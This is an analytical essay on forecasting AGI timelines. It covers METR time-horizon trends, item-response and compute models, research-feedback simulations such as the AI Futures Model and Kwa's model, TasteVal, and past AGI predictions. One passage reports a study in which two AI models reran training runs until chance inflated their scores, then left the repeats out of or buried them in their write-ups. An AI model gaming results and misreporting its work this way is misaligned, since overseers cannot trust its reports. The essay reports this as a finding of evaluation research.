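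Meanwhile, the tasks were becoming too easy to measure the newest AIs precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that interval spans 13 months of progress. When an AI completes almost every task, there are too few failures to pinpoint the task length at which its success rate falls to half, so the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve. METR (2026) found that correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting lowered recent horizons by up to 20 per cent but had less effect on earlier ones. From May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

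METR's November report used new, harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR estimated how long the longest new tasks would take people, so long time horizons may be less accurate than short ones.

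### Extrapolating from 27 hours

A horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, is 74 times as long as one of 27 hours, or 6.2 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, reaching it would take 22 months. A horizon of 200,000 hours, or a century of work, is 12.9 doublings away and would take 46 months.

Now suppose that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. The first takes 3.6 months, the second 3.24, and so on. The time for n doublings is

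3.6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 36 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months. This is hyperbolic growth, as in Roodman's equation for world output, but with a scale effect B of only 0.15.

| Assumption | 2,000 hours | 200,000 hours | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 43 months | 90 months | Never |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 22 months | 46 months | Never |
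| First doubling 3.6 months, each 10 per cent faster | 17 months | 27 months | 36 months |

The choice of threshold affects the forecast less if growth accelerates. Raising the threshold 100-fold adds two years to the forecast if the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, but only nine months on the accelerating curve.

After six months, the accelerating curve is only 5 per cent higher than the exponential. After a year, it reaches 389 hours and the exponential reaches 272, a ratio of 1.4, while the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of 12. Several models with better measurements would narrow the uncertainty, but another year of data might still not be enough to tell which curve is right.

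Past data do not help much either. Traced back from 27 hours, the exponential curve reaches 50 minutes 18 months earlier, and the accelerating curve reaches it 25 months earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out 21 months before METR's November report, which falls between the two, and METR measured its horizon on different tasks. Jonas Moss's February 2026 reanalysis is titled "METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories".

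For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Doubling times have since shortened, which is evidence against a single exponential for the whole period. A forecaster could model this as a single change to a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, or as steady acceleration. METR rejects S-curves for now because growth has shown no sign of slowing.

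One argument for expecting eventual acceleration is that an AI that could do everything people can do would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. If such an AI arrives at a finite date, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. The AI Futures Model allows for this by letting each doubling of the horizon be easier than the last.

The argument is weaker for METR's actual measure. People also fail at long tasks, but METR bases a task's length only on the people who succeeded. An AI exactly as good as METR's testers would fail as often as they do, so its horizon might be finite. The argument also implies no start date for the acceleration.

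### Is a task twice as long twice as hard?

METR's logistic curve assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with item-response theory, a set of methods that exam designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. Their main model, fitted to 26 AIs and 228 tasks, gives each task its own difficulty θ:

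ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

θ = f(log₂ t) + group effect + task effect

The constant β is the same for every AI, and α measures an AI's ability. The function f converts the time a task takes humans into an average difficulty. It can be nonlinear, but longer tasks cannot be easier on average. The other terms allow some groups of tasks, and some individual tasks, to be harder than their length suggests. Nguyen and Fithian estimate a task's difficulty by combining the results of every AI that tried it with a prior based on its human time.

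They found that f was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are 10-fold increases. To check the model, they fitted it to four-fifths of the task groups and predicted the results on the rest, rotating which fifth they left out. The model did better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the different methods gave nearly the same results.

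Their model also allows for correlation between repeated attempts at the same task. If attempts were independent, an AI's attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60 per cent of cases, but this happened in 83 per cent. METR found a similar pattern for GPT-5. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. An AI with a two-hour horizon is therefore closer to being able to do half of all two-hour tasks than to having an even chance of success on each one.

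Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they rescaled their ability scores to METR's units, the scores almost exactly matched METR's horizons, and did so more closely than the horizons Nguyen and Fithian had estimated themselves. METR's straight line may therefore reflect a general ability that only roughly corresponds to how long tasks take humans.

This makes extrapolation harder to justify. Suppose ability keeps rising at a constant rate. If f flattened for tasks longer than a week, because they mostly consist of more of the same work, the horizon would rise sharply. If f steepened, because long projects need planning and judgement that short ones do not, the horizon would grow more slowly. We cannot tell from existing tasks which to expect.

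Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. If so, there is no clear answer to whether ability itself is growing exponentially, but a forecaster can still ask when a measure will reach a given level.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses item-response methods to combine many benchmarks. It treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as

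1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. If a is 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88 per cent, and one four units above it scores 98. Scores on that benchmark can hardly show the difference between them, but a harder benchmark can. The index can also compare an old model that took only easy tests with a new one that took only hard ones, as long as other models took both.

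The index depends less on any one set of tasks than a time horizon does, but its units have no everyday meaning, so nobody can tell from its definition alone what score would amount to AGI.

METR used Anthropic's internal version of this index to estimate that progress at the company had doubled in speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, so what used to be a year of progress would take about four to nine months. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on the index.

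The index has only a short record at the new pace, and that record can be interpreted in more than one way. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that the data also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with faster growth. Anyone who extrapolates the doubled rate is in effect assuming that such jumps will keep happening.

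### If computation grows more slowly

Horizons grew while companies were spending far more on computation every year, which may not continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled the connection. They assume that the horizon Y depends on effective compute, the product of training computation C and an algorithm multiplier A. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which use computation E:

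dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) × E^λ

A positive b means that progress gets harder as algorithms improve. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/b times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments keep the same shares of total computation. The growth rates are then related by

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/b) × growth of computation

where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1 per cent more training computation. They argue that γ is constant, because both the horizon and computation grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. Halving the growth rate of computation would therefore halve the growth rate of the horizon.

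Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size. The horizon grew roughly as training computation raised to the power γ, with γ about 0.45, so 10 times the computation gave a horizon 2.8 times as long. The gains flattened somewhat for the largest models. Most of these horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the researchers do not consider the test decisive.

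They then applied OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80 per cent reliability arrives seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them must come after the slowdown. If γ falls as computation grows, as the flattening suggests, the delay for a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven.

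These dates start from the old seven-month doubling time. At the November 2026 rate, the horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) around September 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. In OpenAI's data, computation and horizons had both grown about 3.3-fold a year, so under the model, 10-fold annual growth in horizons would require computation to grow about 10-fold a year. If computation has not grown that fast, something outside the model is contributing, such as reinforcement learning or AI's own work on research.

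Whitfill and colleagues explicitly exclude AI's contribution to algorithmic progress. They assume that computation limits this progress and that extra researchers, human or artificial, make no difference. Including human researchers in the model changes the result little, since halving the growth of computation then cuts horizon growth by 45 per cent instead of 50. Including AI researchers could change it far more, because their numbers and ability would rise with the horizon.

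### Higher reliability and other kinds of work

A system that fails half the time is of limited use for work that is hard to check. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent reliability and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. This 5.5-fold gap implies a slope (β) of about 0.56 on METR's logistic curve. Extending the curve to 99 per cent reliability gives a horizon of roughly 30 seconds.

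That last figure is not a measurement. METR does not report 99 per cent horizons because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could dominate the result. It expects 99 per cent horizons to grow at a similar rate to the 50 and 80 per cent horizons, because those two trends are very similar. If so, requiring higher reliability delays a milestone by a fixed time. At a 3.6-month doubling time, the gap between GPT-5's 50 and 80 per cent horizons corresponds to a delay of about nine months.

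METR's tasks are also neater than most real work. They come with complete instructions, and the people who attempt them know only as much about the project as a new employee would. Someone familiar with the project would often finish sooner, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon may not be able to do what an experienced employee does in a day. AI agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests did.

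*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At 80 per cent reliability, the horizons Naam estimated for the companies' models from Epoch AI's index were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as in Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than expected from the benchmark trend.

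Part of this gap may come from requests that no AI could fulfil. If 15 per cent of internal tasks are impossible, an AI has to complete 94 per cent of the others to succeed at 80 per cent overall. With GPT-5's β, that requirement shortens the 80 per cent horizon 5.5-fold. Employees' knowledge of their own projects would shorten it further. These effects could plausibly explain much of a 33-fold gap. They do not obviously explain slower growth, which matters more for a forecast than the size of the gap.

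In some fields, the time people need for a task is also a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study that found this time only weakly related to AI's success at understanding videos, and another group's similar finding for a broad range of economically useful tasks. In METR's November tests, models improved on work that is hard to score but remained weaker at judgement than at coding. Newsroom America reports that models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

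METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and AGI has to handle the fields where AI lags most, not only coding. If the horizon in some field is 100 times shorter than in coding but also doubles every 3.6 months, that field is two years behind coding. If it doubles only every seven months, it will take nearly four years to reach coding's present level.

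## Simulations in which AI speeds up AI research

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend assume that whatever drives it will keep working at the same rate, which won't be true if AI does a growing share of AI research. Several forecasters have therefore simulated a feedback loop in which AI automates some research tasks, the faster research raises effective compute, and the resulting AI is more capable and automates more tasks.

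### The research-feedback equation

Most of these simulations rest on some version of one growth equation. It is the equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for algorithms, with labour added:

dA/dt = k × L^α × E^λ × A^(1 − b)

A is the efficiency of AI algorithms, L is research labour, E is the computation available for experiments and k is a constant. The exponents α and λ measure how much extra labour and extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by A gives

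growth rate of A = k × L^α × E^λ × A^(−b)

If b is positive, ideas get harder to find, because the same effort produces slower growth as A rises. When people do all the research, and labour and computation grow steadily, the growth rate settles at

(α × growth of L + λ × growth of E) / b

Suppose α is 0.2, λ is 0.7 and b is 0.65, and that each year staff double and computation grows 2.6-fold. Algorithms then become about 3.5 times as efficient each year, close to several recent estimates.

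A single boost to labour raises this rate only temporarily. If AI permanently doubled research labour in the example, growth would be 15 per cent faster at first but would then fall back to the old rate, because researchers would use up the easier ideas sooner. Algorithms would end up only 2^(α/b) = 1.24 times as efficient as without the boost. Progress stays faster only if AI's contribution keeps growing.

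Once AI does all the research, algorithms that are twice as efficient let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L rises in proportion to A. With the number of chips fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(α − b). Growth accelerates if α is larger than b and slows if α is smaller. The table starts from 5-fold growth a year.

| α − b | Gain after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
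|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 3.7-fold | 9.5-fold | 60-fold |
| 0 | 5-fold | 25-fold | 3,125-fold |
| +0.3 | 9-fold | 76,000-fold | Infinite after 2.1 years |

The results differ by less than a factor of three in the first year, so early data would hardly distinguish an explosion from a fizzle. The infinity arises as it does in Roodman's equation for world output, but real algorithms would reach some limit first.

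Automating all research tasks increases research labour much more than automating most of them. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks almost instantly and people concentrate on the rest, research labour grows by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Automating half the tasks doubles it, automating 90 per cent raises it 10-fold, and automating the last few per cent adds more than automating all the others.

### Davidson's takeoff model and GATE

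Davidson built this loop into a 2023 model. He took the compute requirement for AGI from the biological anchors approach, with a median of about 10³⁶ FLOP using 2022 algorithms. He also set a lower level of effective compute, at which AI could do 20 per cent of tasks. Between the two levels, AI takes over more and more of the work of improving software and chips, so progress is faster than it would be with human researchers alone.

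Davidson drew the inputs at random from his own distributions and ran the model many times. The table gives percentiles for each result separately.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 80th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of AGI | 2029 | 2043 | 2071 | 2100 or later |
| Years from 20 to 100 per cent automation of research and development | 1.6 | 4.3 | 9.6 | 14.6 |

The forecast gives an 89 per cent chance of full economic automation before 2100. The arrival date of AGI is much less certain than the length of the final stretch, because the date depends on an estimated requirement that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

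With Davidson's chosen settings, a single run of the model predicted AGI in 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that updating the model for the faster growth in computation and algorithms since then moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. A rough calculation gives a similar date. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 with an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 10.7 orders of magnitude less than Davidson's median estimate of the compute needed to train AGI. If effective compute keeps growing 15-fold a year, as it has recently, it will close that gap in nine years, in 2031, even without AI speeding up the research.

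GATE, a model that Epoch AI released in 2025, adds a feedback loop through the whole economy, in which automation raises output and so gives investors more to spend on chips and further AI development. With GATE's median settings, AGI arrives in 2034. Both models also simulate the period after AI research is fully automated, but their builders do not claim that the models describe that period well.

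### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI automates coding and then research and becomes superintelligent, all within 2027. They published a timelines model with it. According to *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on the AXRP podcast, the team took the story's date from Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, and his median had moved later by the time they published. The timelines model came late in the project, when changing the story's dates would have required a lot of rewriting, and it served mostly to explain the team's reasoning.

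The model's milestone was the superhuman coder, an AI that would help a company as much as having 30 copies of each of its programmers, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. One version extrapolated METR's time horizons and sped up the trend to account for AI's help with research. With median settings, it forecast the superhuman coder for September 2028 if horizons grew exponentially and for January 2027 if each doubling was easier than the last.

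In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique. One of his main objections was to the accelerating curve, on which each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before. He argued that the curve had little justification, fitted METR's past data poorly and made the starting horizon almost irrelevant.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. An AI with a 15-minute horizon reaches 2,000 hours in 34 months. An AI with a one-second horizon, which could do almost nothing useful, takes 41 months. The weaker AI is only seven months behind, whereas on an exponential curve it would be nearly four years behind. In such a model, the forecast date depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and little on measurements of current AI.

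Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but he defended the accelerating curve and the use of explicit models for forecasting. In July 2025 he moved his median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033, citing the corrections and a METR experiment in which AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down.

The team later found a more basic mistake in their model, which had no diminishing returns to software research. A permanent doubling of research speed therefore doubled the growth rate forever. This is equivalent to setting b to zero in the shared equation, which makes the 1.24-fold gain in the example above grow without limit. A bug had also exaggerated how much AI would help before it could fully automate coding.

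### The AI Futures Model

The same group, now the AI Futures Project, replaced the model with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The new model simulates a leading company's effective compute from projections of its staff and computing power. It has three stages and uses the same equations in all of them.

In the first stage, AI gradually takes over coding. A logistic curve gives the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. The curve's ceiling is 105 per cent so that AI reaches 100 per cent at a finite level of effective compute. Forecasters choose the time horizon they think an Automated Coder needs, and the model converts this into the effective compute required. AI's help with coding makes the Automated Coder's forecast arrival earlier, while slower growth in computation or staff makes it later.

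Adding more coding labour has diminishing returns because programmers also need computing power to run experiments. In the model's median setting, labour and experiments are slight complements (a substitution parameter of −0.15). If the two had equal weight, unlimited labour would raise research effort at most about 100-fold unless computing power also increased.

The second stage depends on research taste, the ability to choose good research directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. It ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher. In the third stage, AI runs all the research and improves towards superintelligence. The project defines superintelligence as an AI that, on virtually all cognitive tasks, is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional.

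The speed of the third stage depends mainly on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. If it does, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last, which the project calls a "taste-only singularity". This does not happen with Lifland's median settings, where each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the one before. In the older AI 2027 model, each doubling took about 30 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take 45 months in the newer model and 17 in the older one. Lifland's settings are very uncertain, though, and doublings get faster in 38 per cent of his simulations.

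### New equations and new data

With Lifland's median settings, the December 2025 model predicted that the superhuman coder would arrive in December 2031. That was 3.25 years later than the old model's exponential version predicted and five years later than its accelerating version did. The project attributed a share of the five-year difference to each of the changes it had made.

| Change | Delay | Kind of change |
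|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research, and less help from AI before it automates coding | About 2 years | Equations, including the bug |
| Computation for experiments becomes an input | About 1 year | Equations |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year | Assumptions about the future |
| Revised settings, mostly for time horizons | About 1 year | Partly data |

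Only 0.6 years of the delay clearly came from new measurements, which showed horizons at 80 per cent reliability growing more slowly than the team had expected. At least three of the five years came from changes to the equations. The old model's spread of dates did not include this structural uncertainty.

The next revision, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the forecasts earlier instead. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The revision was based on new data from METR, which had enlarged its set of tasks and tested new models. The results continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

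Part of Kokotajlo's shift, however, came from his judgement about the horizon an Automated Coder would need, which no measurement establishes. He lowered it from three years to one, at 80 per cent reliability, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

The AI Futures Project had become uneasy about relying on that choice, so in its mid-2026 update it added two other ways to set the effective compute required for an Automated Coder. One extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The other uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown 10-fold for every 15-point increase on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. All three methods gave similar dates, and the overall forecasts moved only slightly earlier.

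Kokotajlo took the agreement between the three methods as a reason for more confidence. It justifies some, but the same few people chose the settings for all three. They say they tried not to look at the results before choosing, though Lifland had seen the output of a simpler uplift model, and they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased. The methods also share the rest of the simulation.

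The November 2026 update again came from data, filtering the simulated histories by METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. That speed-up had seemed so unlikely beforehand that the next revision may well have to change the equations.

### Overriding the model

The forecasters adjust the simulation's results before publishing their forecasts. Lifland moved his December 2025 median from late 2030 to mid-2032. He had made a similar adjustment with the AI 2027 model, which gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder. He put his own median at 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes, and by the end of 2025 he thought 2030 had been the better forecast. He made a smaller allowance for unknown errors in the new model because the team had tested it more thoroughly.

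In January 2026 he forecast that the Automated Coder would arrive about 1.5 years later than the model predicted, but that AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive about 1.5 years earlier. The simulation leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, all of which could speed up the later stages. For the same reason, he had raised the estimated chance that superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within three years from 43 to 60 per cent.

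In December 2025 Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the distribution on both sides. He felt intuitively that the Automated Coder was at most five years away, but decided mostly to trust the model instead. Brendan Halstead, another of the modellers, thought the mid-2026 version was too confident. It gave him a 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. He lowered these to 60 and 80 per cent.

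Intuition also explains much of the gap between the forecasters. In the AI Futures Project's account of their disagreement, Lifland guesses that the biggest difference outside the explicit settings is that Kokotajlo feels recent progress in coding agents is leading to an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels it will come later. They also disagree about how fast AI's research taste improves, a setting for which Kokotajlo's median in mid-2026 was 3 and Lifland's was 2.3.

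### Kwa's simpler model

Thomas Kwa of METR published a simpler model in February 2026 to find out whether all this detail was necessary. It has 8 parameters instead of 33, and he built it and wrote it up in about 15 hours. He left out time horizons and research taste, and assumed that AI never fully automates AI research. His median date for 99 per cent automation of AI research is 2032.

Kwa uses the shared equation, with labour multiplied by 1/(1 − f). The automated share f follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute. If X is effective compute and H is the level at which AI automates half of the tasks, the curve implies that

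1 / (1 − f) = 1 + (X/H)^v

where v measures how readily gains in capability turn into automation. The left side is the speed-up from AI. If effective compute grows exponentially, the speed-up minus one therefore grows exponentially too, which is exactly what the AI Futures Project's simple uplift model assumes.

Kwa assumes that computation grows 2.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 5-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. In the middle of his range for v, the speed-up minus one then doubles every nine months. Kokotajlo estimates a doubling time of five months for coding, about the same as in Kwa's fastest case. Surveys of Anthropic's employees imply two months, or 3.5 months after a correction for an unusually strong model, although employees may overestimate how much AI helps them.

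We can also roughly reproduce Kwa's date. If AI automated 37.5 per cent of research tasks in January 2026, the speed-up minus one was 0.6. At 99 per cent automation, it would be 99. Growing from 0.6 to 99 takes 7.4 doublings, or 68 months, which gives autumn 2031. Kwa's median is later because he expects growth in computing power and staff to slow from 2029.

Kwa's model cannot produce an explosion in which algorithms improve ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. With partial automation, labour rises only as A^v, so growth accelerates only if αv exceeds b, but the largest αv in his ranges is 0.23 and the smallest b is 0.3. Still, most of his simulations have 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, mainly because computation keeps growing while AI takes over more of the work.

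Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. His model's agreement with the larger one is weaker support than it seems, because he based his model on the larger one and took his parameter values from other timelines models and from asking people informally. He would have liked to test his model on data from before 2025, but AI automated so little research then that almost no such data exists.

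### Working backwards from Anthropic's speed-up

METR's assessment of Anthropic gives some evidence about the size of the feedback loop. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Its central estimate was that progress had doubled in speed. Estimates ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis, and the figure was 1.4-fold when METR included other companies' models.

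Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used the doubling to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithms sped up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra settled on 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

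Labour is also only one input to better algorithms. If labour and experiments matter equally (α = 0.5), labour has to increase by the square of the increase in progress, or roughly 4- to 9-fold. Cotra raises this to about 10-fold to allow for ideas having become harder to find during months of fast progress. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12-fold.

In the middle of Kwa's range, α is 0.21, so improving algorithms 2.5 times as fast would take about 75 times as much labour. Kwa put the labour multiple at 1.3 to 2 in January 2026. The two calculations differ less than they appear to, because Cotra means each researcher works 10 times as fast, while Kwa counts extra workers, who slow each other down. AI may also be helping to choose better experiments, which Kwa's model leaves out.

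### Measuring research taste

Until recently, nobody had measured how well AI chooses experiments, a skill known as research taste, so the modellers guessed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested it on eight research tasks, such as choosing data to train a language model. The AI under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI writes the code. The second AI is the same in every test, to separate taste from coding skill. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts to do the same job with the same coder, and compared the AIs with the best expert on each task.

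They measured taste by how much computing time it saves. An AI that reaches the expert's score in 20 hours of computing time instead of 40 has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.4. Multipliers had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months since.

In Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings for the AI Futures Model, taste doubled about every 8 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. TasteVal implied a faster rate, a doubling every 4.6 points, and Jaffe and Sherburn put that rate into the model with Kokotajlo's settings.

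| | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, and their other measurements give good reasons for caution. The quality of the AIs' final results, regardless of how much computation they used, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no clear acceleration. Scores usually improve slowly late in a run, so a slightly better result can correspond to a large reduction in the computation needed to reach a given score. AIs are also getting better at predicting the results of experiments, but at the current pace they would not close 90 per cent of the gap to the best possible predictions until October 2030.

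The tasks are also easier to judge than most research, since each ran on a single chip and had a fast, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, multipliers fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The fall was similar for an older and a newer model, so multipliers may grow at the same rate on messier work. In the strongest human runs, people first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. The AI whose transcripts the researchers compared with these runs rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. But an Opus 5.5 run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's, so a larger budget might improve its results.

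The same measurements can be put into Tom Cunningham and colleagues' economic model of when AI could sustain faster progress by itself. They had estimated that AI's contribution to research was growing too slowly for that. Adding the measured improvement in taste makes faster progress self-sustaining for most of the values they consider plausible, but only if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of spending still goes to human researchers, faster progress is self-sustaining only in the upper half of their range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of the budget.

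TasteVal gives the AI a fixed problem, so it doesn't measure the ability to choose problems worth solving. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AIs the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The AIs matched the broad directions of the published work but did far worse on specific approaches. This comparison may understate their ability, since an excellent idea that no human pursued would get no credit. Researchers' opinions of proposals are also an imperfect standard. Anthropic built a benchmark from experienced AI safety researchers' preferences within 92 pairs of proposals, and estimates that human researchers agree with its labels only 77 per cent of the time.

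### Failing to invent a training method

Research also requires new ideas, and here the evidence is worse for the fast simulations. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Most tuned or combined known techniques, some modified one, and none contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so an AI may not need to invent anything to match people on tasks of this size.

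In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) directly tested whether AI can invent new methods. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each and asked for a new way to train a language model after pretraining. They compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither AI had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes.

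After Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. Sol apparently did this by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both AIs repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, knowing that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

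Carrying out a known idea was also difficult. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding the method from memory.

This is a single task, and the two models that had not seen the answer are older than the best one in TasteVal. But the unreliable reports matter for the feedback loop even if the ideas are good. If people have to check every result, and checking takes up 5 per cent of research work, AI can multiply research labour at most 20-fold, however fast it does the rest.

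## How past forecasts compare with what happened

Hindcasts, such as those on 53 technologies and on world output, test forecasts that a modeller makes after the outcome is known. People have also published many AI forecasts in advance, when nobody could adjust them to fit the result, but few of those about AGI can be scored yet. In November 2026 even the AI Futures Project, whose dates are among the earliest, thought the Superhuman AI Researcher had yet to arrive. Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

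Until AGI arrives, we can only score forecasts of its arrival whose predicted dates have passed, and all of those were too early. This would be true even if forecasters as a group had no bias. Forecasts of benchmark scores, revenue and other near-term quantities are more informative because they can turn out too high or too low.

### Old predictions of AGI

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published the best-known study of old predictions, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, in 2012. They used a collection of 257 statements about the future of AI, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. They reduced each timeline to a single date, and more than a third of these dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Predictions that had already failed were much like the rest, and experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts.

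Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that the comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error, which Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged. AI Impacts, which also runs the surveys of AI researchers, later edited the dataset and found in a new analysis that people working specifically on AGI had expected it much sooner than other AI researchers had. The dataset is also a biased sample, since people who expect AGI soon have more reason to make public predictions about it.

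A common joke is that AGI is always 20 years away. A forecaster can say this every year without contradiction, because if AGI has a constant 3.4 per cent chance of arriving each year until it arrives, the median wait is always 20 years. At that rate, the chance of no AGI between 1950 and 2012 would be 12 per cent, so its absence is evidence against such forecasts, but not strong evidence.

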